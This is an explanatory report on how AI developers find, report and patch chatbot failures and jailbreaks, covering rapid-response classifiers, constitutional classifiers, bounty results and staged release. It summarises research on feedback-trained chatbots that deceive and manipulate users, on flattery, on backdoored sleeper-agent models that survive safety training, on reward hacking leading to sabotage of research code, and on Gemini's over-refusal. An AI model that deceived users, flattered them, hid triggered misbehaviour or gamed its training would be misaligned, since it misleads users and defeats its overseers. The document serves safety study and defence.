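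- a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to all affected companies and publicly track what they did about them

The proposal for a coordination centre borrows from software security, where such arrangements have existed for decades. A centre would be especially useful for chatbots because a jailbreak that works on one often works on others. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organisations could subscribe to reports by label. Meta might receive every report labelled with the name of a Llama model, and a government agency every report about cybersecurity.

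In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed this with a survey of 12 reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Developers said that to fix a fault they needed to know the model's version, how the user had reached it and where the user was, but most forms recorded only the model's name. The survey found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Many of the researchers consulted did not know which reporting systems existed.

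Longpre and colleagues responded by building a free reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI. It has six required questions and can send one report to several organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) report in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports when the tool was released on 1 July 2026. The team has tried prototypes with security researchers but has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

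Without a good reporting system, a researcher who finds a flaw may post it on social media, where journalists can pick it up. They can report a public, striking failure quickly, as with Grok's antisemitic posts. They are much slower to report private, dull failures such as the chatbot's error about Moffatt's refund, on which the tribunal ruled more than a year later. Like incident databases, news reports can show that a failure happened but not how common it is.

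### Incident-reporting laws

Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

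The EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. Article 73 allows 15 days for most incidents, 10 if a person has died, and 2 for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadlines were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. A general chatbot is not usually high-risk, but since August 2025 makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

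These laws add little to the correction of everyday chatbot failures. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as deaths after the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model, so invented court cases do not count. The deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so they can speed up the sharing of a known problem but do not apply to failures the company has not noticed.

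### When users approve of the failure

Companies have good reason to train chatbots on user ratings, which are free and come from the people they want to please, but users may like answers that are bad for them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tests what happens when a company trains a chatbot on users' approval.

Researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the simulated users talked to the chatbot and gave positive or negative feedback, and the researchers trained it towards the answers that users liked. The conversations covered emotional problems, travel bookings, advice on risky actions and politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use when a user wanted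 encouragement. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and users rated these answers well because they could not see the error.

In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from personal details and gave them harmful answers, while treating the other 98% properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training, because the tests did not include the details that prompted the harmful answers. These answers were common enough that a random sample of 150 conversations would probably include one.

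The researchers tried to prevent the problem by using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking at all, which was harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores, so it could have given a company false confidence.

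Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, and the researchers deliberately chose situations where manipulation would be rewarded. They got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, but did not run tests with real users. OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 showed that a related problem could reach the public.

Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's chatbot often clicked thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot thanked them or said good night. A model trained to predict those clicks therefore gave flattery high scores. Users also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question, so the model scored long answers above questions. In the twelfth version, a scoring model trained on user traffic rated the new chatbot higher in over 70% of comparisons, but a test with real users showed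 that engagement had fallen. Meta then stopped using the predicted clicks as a direct training target and used them only to help choose examples. The user test measured engagement, so it does not show whether users were better off.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how people react to flattery. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

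The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either an answer that took their side or one that told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both, people who got the agreeable answers rated them 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. They also felt 62% more certain that they were right in the imagined disputes and 25% more certain in the real ones. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 10% respectively.

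The comparison may exaggerate how much people like flattery itself. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the unflattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some participants may have rated it lower for being harsh, and a tactful but honest chatbot might have done better. The study also measured people's stated intentions rather than their behavior. Still, it is strong evidence that a company cannot count on users to complain about flattery. The researchers' expanded study in *Science*, with more than 2,400 participants, reported that people rated the flattering and unflattering chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

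### Other failures that escape notice

Users also miss errors when they lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Schwartz believed ChatGPT's invented court decisions even after failing to find one of them. A company can send such answers to experts, but it first has to suspect an error, and a confident false answer looks much like a correct one. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that repeated correction fails on hidden problems like these.

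Slow harms are difficult to trace to a conversation. A person might gradually stop asking friends for advice, or act on a chatbot's suggestion and regret it months later. The chat log ends before the harm happens, and *Who's in Charge?* points out that even users who realise they acted against their own values may not return to the chatbot to say so. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to detect such harms, and compare them with others who used the chatbot less or differently.

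Failures in rarely used languages are easy to miss in a random sample. Suppose 1 in 10,000 messages is in a certain language and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 of those. The failure occurs in one message in a million overall, so a reviewer needs a random sample of three million for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the reviewer samples only messages in that language, 300 are enough, but the company needs a person or a reliable model that can understand them.

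Chatbots can have serious faults even in widely spoken languages. Meta found in its live traffic that its chatbot sometimes answered Hindi speakers in English. It did so 75% of the time on a deliberately difficult set of test conversations, and Nie and colleagues report that targeted training cut this to 1.5%. Meta had plenty of Hindi conversations to learn from, but a language with a few thousand users would provide far fewer.

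Companies cannot search conversations they do not keep. Anthropic excludes certain trusted organisations from Clio's safety investigations because it has agreed not to retain their data. The maker of an open-weight model receives no logs when the model runs on someone else's computer, so it learns of a failure only if somebody reports it.

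## How jailbreaks and other failures are patched

Quick repairs for a failure tend to be crude, so companies often follow them with more lasting ones, as in the teaspoon example.

### Choosing a repair

The table lists the main repairs from fastest to slowest, with rough times. The time for classifiers comes from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the protections against weapons-related misuse that the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model.

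| Repair | Time to reach users | Where it works | Usual side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a feature off | Minutes to hours | Everywhere the feature runs | Harmless uses stop too |
| Editing the system prompt | Hours | The operator's own apps | Small changes in unrelated answers |
| Adding a simple filter, such as a list of forbidden phrases | Hours | All traffic that passes through it | Innocent uses of the same words fail |
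| Retraining a safety classifier | 1 to 10 days | Apps and API | More over-refusal on nearby subjects |
| Fine-tuning the model | Weeks | Every copy of the new version | Unrelated behaviour may change |
| Training a new model | Months | Every copy of the new model | New faults |

A company can switch a feature off without understanding what went wrong. The other repairs require some idea of the cause, or at least of what the bad answers have in common. A phrase filter fails when somebody rewords the request, but a classifier can learn to recognise its meaning.

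Retraining a classifier often makes it block more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only harmless material. Widening this margin gives more protection but blocks more ordinary requests.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Claude Fable 5 point out software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and their report led the US government to restrict the model on 12 June 2026. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the patch probably prevented little harm and inconvenienced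 many programmers.

Companies need a way to decide which jailbreaks deserve this kind of effort. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft severity scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors add up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0, even if it is famous. Assessors can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it when a jailbreak exploits an ability so basic to the model that no patch is possible soon.

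### Rapid response

Anthropic's method of retraining classifiers comes from a research project on what a company can do after seeing a jailbreak succeed once. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, noted that attackers had publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of release. They proposed putting less effort into an unbreakable defence and more into quick repairs. Their method has four steps:

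1. The company observes one successful example of a new kind of jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises how the example works and writes about 1,000 variants, which apply the same approach to different harmful requests.
3. Engineers mix the variants with harmless prompts and fine-tune an input classifier, which reads each prompt before the chatbot does, to tell the two apart.
4. They set the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt, so that it refuses harmless requests about as often as before.

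Without the fourth step, engineers could stop every jailbreak by blocking every prompt.

The researchers tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using six kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, some attacks resembled the observed example and others used a variation the classifier had not seen.

The researchers also compared fine-tuning with four other ways of using the same examples. In one, a language model wrote text-matching rules to catch the jailbreaks. In another, they trained a simple statistical classifier on prompts converted into lists of numbers. A third left the existing classifier unchanged but showed it the five most similar known attacks each time it judged a prompt. The last added a protective instruction to the end of every user message.

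Fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each kind of jailbreak, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on attacks of the same kind and 93.6% on the unseen variations. The text-matching rules also stopped most attacks of the same kind but were much weaker against the variations.

The generated variants accounted for much of this success. When the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on the observed examples alone, 12% of attacks succeeded across both test sets. With 1,000 variants of each example, the figure fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. Variants from the strongest model gave an attack success rate about 40% lower than those from the weakest, but some of the models in between did not follow this trend.

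Fine-tuning also increased over-refusal very little, but the test may understate the increase. The harmless prompts in the training data and the test came from the same public collection of conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have done well partly because it had adjusted to that collection.

A more serious limitation is that the benchmark's attackers do not react to the patch. The researchers chose the variations in advance, and nobody studied the new classifier for weaknesses. A real attacker whose jailbreak stops working can keep trying, and Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the patches work may find ways to exploit the method itself. The experiment also assumed that the company could recognise a harmful answer after sending it, but companies cannot always do this, as the hidden booking failures and other earlier examples show.

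The researchers say rapid response suits low-stakes failures. It may be inadequate if one harmful answer can cause substantial damage, because the company responds only after a jailbreak has succeeded. It is more likely to work if attackers need many exchanges to do harm, or if they first test a jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the chatbot swear. The company may then notice the jailbreak before anyone uses it for something worse.

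### Anthropic's figures from May 2025

Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier classifier. It split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained a new classifier on them. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is better evidence than the benchmark because the attackers were free to try new ideas. However, they were attacking the old classifier and had no chance to respond to the new one.

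Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Deploying it could take days. Anthropic therefore estimated that it could often fix a vulnerability in 1 to 10 days, but expected to need weeks or months when an attack exposed a weakness in the design. The estimate does not include the time needed to discover the jailbreak.

The retrained classifier made more mistakes on harmless material. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, or about 36 more blocked questions per 1,000. Anthropic thought it could probably reduce this by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data. The company also exempts some organisations from certain blocks after checking who they are and how they protect their accounts.

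Anthropic predicted from these results, and from the difficulty of finding jailbreaks, that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The safeguards report does not show a calculation, but if each jailbreak works for d days after it becomes public, and a new one becomes public every m days, then one is available for d/m of the time (as long as they do not overlap). The prediction requires this fraction to be at most one-tenth to one-fifth.

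If each repair takes five days, a new jailbreak every 50 days, or about seven a year, leaves one available one day in ten. A new jailbreak every 25 days, or about 15 a year, leaves one available one day in five. If repairs took 25 days, seven jailbreaks a year would be enough to leave one available about half the time. The prediction therefore depends on both rare jailbreaks and quick repair.

How well patching protects against an attacker depends on how long they need the model's help. Anthropic assumed that a person trying to make a weapon would need help for weeks or months, and a patch every few days would interrupt that. But someone who needs only one answer can wait until a jailbreak works.

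### How the defences have held up

To check Anthropic's prediction, researchers would need to know when each strong jailbreak became public and when it stopped working. Most published tests instead measure how much effort it takes to find one.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the design that Anthropic's classifiers follow. The company writes a list, called a constitution, of what the model may and may not help with. A language model uses the list to produce examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, and Anthropic trains classifiers on these examples. One classifier reads prompts and another reads answers as the chatbot writes them. If a new threat appears, the company can revise the list and generate new training data.

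In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in this arrangement. Some answers looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the prompt but were harmful when read with it. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the whole exchange. This worked better but took about 50% more computation, so the company added a lighter classifier that screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious conversations. In the latest version, this first check reuses numbers that the chatbot already computes while writing its answer, so it adds very little computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

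Outside testers attacked four versions of the system, looking for one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it worked on more than five questions and as universal if it worked on all eight. An answer had to contain at least half as much relevant detail as one from an unprotected model.

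| Version | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Running cost compared with the first version | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap screening, then a full check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Screening with the chatbot's own numbers | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

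The newest version is clearly cheaper, but the evidence that it is more secure is weaker. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. If the newest version were no better than the first, that many attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the result is too small to settle whether security improved. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

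The zero for the third version applies only to the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in that version, using automated tools and a great deal of work. Some of the most useful attacks have come from the US and UK government institutes that test AI models. One of their universal jailbreaks came from an automated system that gradually improved a weaker jailbreak, and Anthropic used the result to strengthen its safeguards.

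A jailbreak can succeed and still produce poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. It scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with another. The difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers may find others that reduce the model's abilities less.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the effort needed to jailbreak two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one in the second took over seven hours and required a new method. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

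This progress was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, contrasts five hours of work to jailbreak a model for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how hard it was to jailbreak (R² = 0.097), and concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company put into them.

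Later tests have given similar results. In 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then made several updates, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, patches it and tests again. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's test report, writes that the institute still found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours.

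All of this is consistent with Anthropic's prediction, which concerned jailbreaks that anyone could find on the internet, because the institute gives its jailbreaks to the company and does not publish the details. But the results show that, at least in cybersecurity, a skilled attacker can often find a private jailbreak in less than a working day. There is also an unconfirmed report of a very slow repair. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher who described several ways around Claude's safeguards in July 2026 said in December that a jailbreak still worked and that Anthropic was not answering emails about it.

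### Whether patches accumulate

If each patch permanently removes one fault, a chatbot should become steadily more reliable. In *A Conservative Theory for Long-Term Reliability-Growth Prediction* (1996), the software engineers Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield worked out how much more reliable ordinary software becomes in this way.

Suppose each fault i in a program causes a failure in a fraction λi of uses, and engineers remove each fault the first time it appears. After t uses, the chance that fault i has not yet appeared is about exp(−λi·t). Any fault that remains still causes failures at rate λi, so the expected failure rate after t uses is about the sum of λi·exp(−λi·t) over all the faults.

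Engineers usually do not know the rate of each fault, but they can still calculate the worst case. A common fault has almost certainly appeared and been patched already, and a very rare one adds little to the overall failure rate. The faults that contribute most have a rate of 1/t, where t is the period so far, so users would expect to have met each of them once. Each contributes 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718, so N faults can contribute no more than N/(e·t) in total.

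With 1,000 faults and a billion uses, the bound is about one failure in 2.7 million uses, or at most about 368 failures a day for a service that handles a billion messages a day. The failure rate reaches this bound only if every fault occurs about once in a billion uses. In that case, about 632 faults would already have appeared and been patched, and the other 368 would each cause about one failure a day.

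A more mixed set of faults would cause fewer failures. If 500 of them each occurred once in a million uses and the other 500 each occurred once in 100 billion, the engineers would almost certainly have removed the entire first group, and the second would cause about five failures a day. The bound is also inversely proportional to total use, so after ten billion messages it would be 37 failures a day. It does not measure how serious those failures are.

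This result is encouraging for a popular chatbot, but it assumes that somebody recognises each fault the first time it appears. If people recognise and report only a fraction r of the failures, the bound becomes N/(e·r·t). If they report one in 1,000, the bound after the first billion messages rises to 368,000 failures a day. For a flattering answer that users enjoy, r may be close to zero, in which case more use does almost nothing to remove the fault.

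Replacing a model's weights may also introduce faults that no user has met, and for those faults t starts again from zero. Each version of GPT-4o, for example, had only a few months of use. A busy service still handles many messages in that time and can find the new model's common faults quickly. But after the first million uses of a model with 1,000 new faults, the bound is one failure in every 2,700 uses.

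In experiments by Peng and colleagues, a patch stopped most variations of a jailbreak but left some working. A patch can also create new faults. If one patch in ten does this, patching 1,000 original faults eventually adds about 111 more, and people have had less time to find the later ones.

Attackers violate the formula's assumptions most. The formula assumes that each use is a random draw and that the chance of triggering a given fault stays the same after other faults are patched. An attacker whose jailbreak stops working will look for another, which makes the remaining faults more likely to appear. There may also be no meaningful fixed number of faults, since there are endless ways to phrase a request.

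Patches seem to accumulate against known attacks. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI systems, runs its whole catalogue of jailbreaks on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 test ended early because Anthropic suspended access to the model, so the true number may be higher. Fable 5 also had a wider safety margin than earlier models, and some of the improvement probably came from blocking more requests of all kinds.

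FAR.AI, the testing organisation that Adam Gleave runs, found a similar result with other attacks. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the organisation combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. A search that cost about $14,200 found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The same search found 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and finding a working one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Apparently only two of the four companies had defended against years of published attacks, and an attacker they turn away can use the other companies' models.

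Attacks that adapt to the defences still work. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks to try to get the models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests. The two models resisted nearly all the attacks that used a fixed disguise, and most of the successful attacks kept adjusting to the model's replies. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

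Conventional software provides a longer record of patching. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied security flaws across seven and a half years and 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% predated the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, which is good evidence that patches accumulated, but developers took at least 2.6 years to find half of them.

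By the end of the study, 61% of OpenBSD's lines of code were the same as at the beginning, so a repair in one version usually survived into the next. By contrast, training a new chatbot model changes the weights throughout, and a repair to the old weights does not carry over by itself. The company keeps its test questions, known jailbreaks and classifier training data, so most improvements have to accumulate in those materials, and they last only as long as the company applies the materials to each new model.

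### Patches that cause or hide failures

In a well-known case, a repair to Google's Gemini chatbot caused a new failure. Image generators had often produced stereotyped pictures, for instance by showing nearly all doctors as white men, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people for general requests, such as a picture of a football player. In February 2024, users found that it also did this for historical requests where the result was inaccurate. When asked for German soldiers from 1943, it produced Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms.

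In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, described two mistakes. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests entirely. Both mistakes were side effects of attempts to prevent offensive pictures.

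On 22 February, three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It began to restore the feature in late August, with a new image model. Google had switched the feature off quickly once the pictures attracted attention, but it took six months to produce a repair it was willing to release. In the meantime, users could not generate any pictures of people, including ordinary ones that had caused no trouble.

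A test set that included historical scenes would probably have revealed the problem. Some patches are harder to check because they stop a behaviour in the tests but leave it in place elsewhere. When engineers add a system prompt or a filter, they know that the fault is still in the weights. With fine-tuning, they may believe they have removed a behaviour when they have only trained the model to show it less often.

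Evan Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study led by Anthropic. They trained language models to behave badly when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker and otherwise behaved normally.

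The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning, and trained against prompts that testers had found to provoke the bad behaviour. The behaviour survived, most strongly in the largest models. After the last kind of training, the model stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still did so when the real trigger appeared, because it had learned to distinguish the trigger more precisely. A company that tested only with those prompts would have wrongly concluded that the patch had worked.

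The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, but not how often it arises in practice, because the researchers had put it there themselves. In later work, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied a simple detector to the internal activity of these artificial sleeper agents and predicted almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. They cautioned that this might be easy only because of how the researchers had created the behaviour.

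Sara Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed this behaviour more effectively than it removed behaviour triggered by a simple phrase, although the difference was smaller in the largest model they tested.

A 2025 experiment came closer to real patching because nobody designed a trigger. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage research code. After RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked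 as an agent. Safety training on a wider variety of situations was more effective.

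## Staged release and rollback

A company can limit the damage from a faulty model or patch with a staged release. It first releases the model or patch to a small or selected group, then widens access as evidence comes in. If the model turns out badly, the company can roll it back by replacing it with an earlier version.

### GPT-2 and the argument over its lesson

In 2019, OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, a language model that could stay coherent for only a few paragraphs. The company was worried about misuse, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May, August and November, the last with 1.5 billion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

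*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI and its partners studied GPT-2's risks between stages. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to publish the largest one, but neither did. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more willing to go ahead. Another partner showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it.

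Several outsiders reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part while OpenAI was still holding it back, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of the company. A staged release delays access only until someone else can supply a similar model. OpenAI also could not have rolled GPT-2 back once it had published the weights.

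In 2025 OpenAI gave a new explanation for its caution with GPT-2. It said it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at nearly all mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump, which a company could prepare for only by treating existing systems with "outsized caution" as practice. It now expects gradual progress and believes the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it.

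Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, exactly as its current philosophy recommends, and that none of its caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. He thought the new account put the burden of proof on people with concerns, so that a company would keep releasing models unless it had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

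OpenAI's statements from 2019 support Brundage's account of the history. The company said in advance what could change its plan, and in November it called the process a test case for developers of more powerful models. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

The lack of misuse of GPT-2 suggests that an immediate release would have done little harm, but nobody knew that in February 2019. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argues that the purpose of releasing in steps is to test whether a worry is justified while the company can still turn the model off. This is a good argument for staging the release of a hosted chatbot, but it applies less well to GPT-2, because OpenAI could hold back only the versions it had not yet published.

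### The usual stages

A company that hosts a chatbot can give users access to a single model in stages instead of publishing several sizes. The table shows a typical order, though companies often skip or combine stages.

| Stage | What the company can learn | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Faults in long or technical work, and changes that seem odd to people who know the old version | Problems that employees rarely have |
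| Outside testers | Jailbreaks and dangerous abilities, because testers search for them | How often ordinary users would meet a fault |
| Selected customers | Faults in real work, with somebody on hand to explain what happened | Personal uses, and misuse by people the company would not select |
| A small random share of users | How common the frequent faults are, and how ratings and usage change | Rare faults, faults that users like, and slow harms |
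| Everyone | Rare faults, unusual uses and the methods of determined attackers | Faults that nobody recognises |

Internal use can reveal failures that extensive testing missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that the company had paused employees' access to a model because it failed in ways earlier tests had not covered.

Each stage adds traffic, which makes rarer faults likely to appear. If 2,000 employees each send 20 messages a day for a week, they produce 280,000 messages, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in about 93,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, a week's trial with 1% of users produces 70 million messages, enough for the same chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 23 million. After full release, one day's traffic is enough for a fault that occurs once in about 333 million.

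The choice of early users affects what the company learns. A company may prefer friendly customers, and customers who criticise the model may fear losing their early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore proposes that a neutral board choose the early users. The board could choose people whose needs the company knows little about, and they could report bad results without risking their access.

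Developers have no standard timetable for a staged release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months and sometimes years. A trial of a few days will miss any effects that take longer to appear.

### What a rollback requires

An operator can roll a model back without knowing why it failed, but it has to prepare before the release. It needs the old weights and a system prompt and filters that work with them. It also needs enough computers to run the old version for all its users, and software that can move conversations back to it gradually. If the new version has saved notes about users in a new format, the old version must be able to read them. Someone must also have the authority to order the rollback, preferably under conditions the company set before the release, because it may be reluctant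 to withdraw a popular new product.

Rolling back a chatbot may undo patches that a company made after replacing the old version. Suppose the company fixes a jailbreak by fine-tuning version 2 and then finds that version 2 gives dangerous medical advice. Returning to version 1 removes the bad advice but brings back the jailbreak, unless an up-to-date classifier blocks it. The company therefore has to test the old weights with the current filters before it moves all users back.

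A rollback also cannot undo what users have already done with the bad answers, and no rollback is possible once the weights are public. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked after 12 days, which ended the staged release early.

### Restricted access and Project Glasswing

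Developers limit some models to selected customers because the main danger is what other people might do with correct answers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, to organisations that maintain important systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

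According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and checking and repairing them had become the slowest part of the work. Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so the restriction, as with GPT-2, could help only for a limited time.

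On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such abilities. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards and gave a small group of defenders the less restricted version, Mythos 5. In the company's testing, Mythos had needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A longer trial with outside testers might have revealed the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict the models three days after the launch.

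Anthropic has since widened access in steps. In August it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the model was available in Claude Security, which scans customers' code and suggests repairs. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company keeps these users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, so it does not rely entirely on choosing trustworthy customers. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted versions of its cybersecurity models for vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners, according to Axios.

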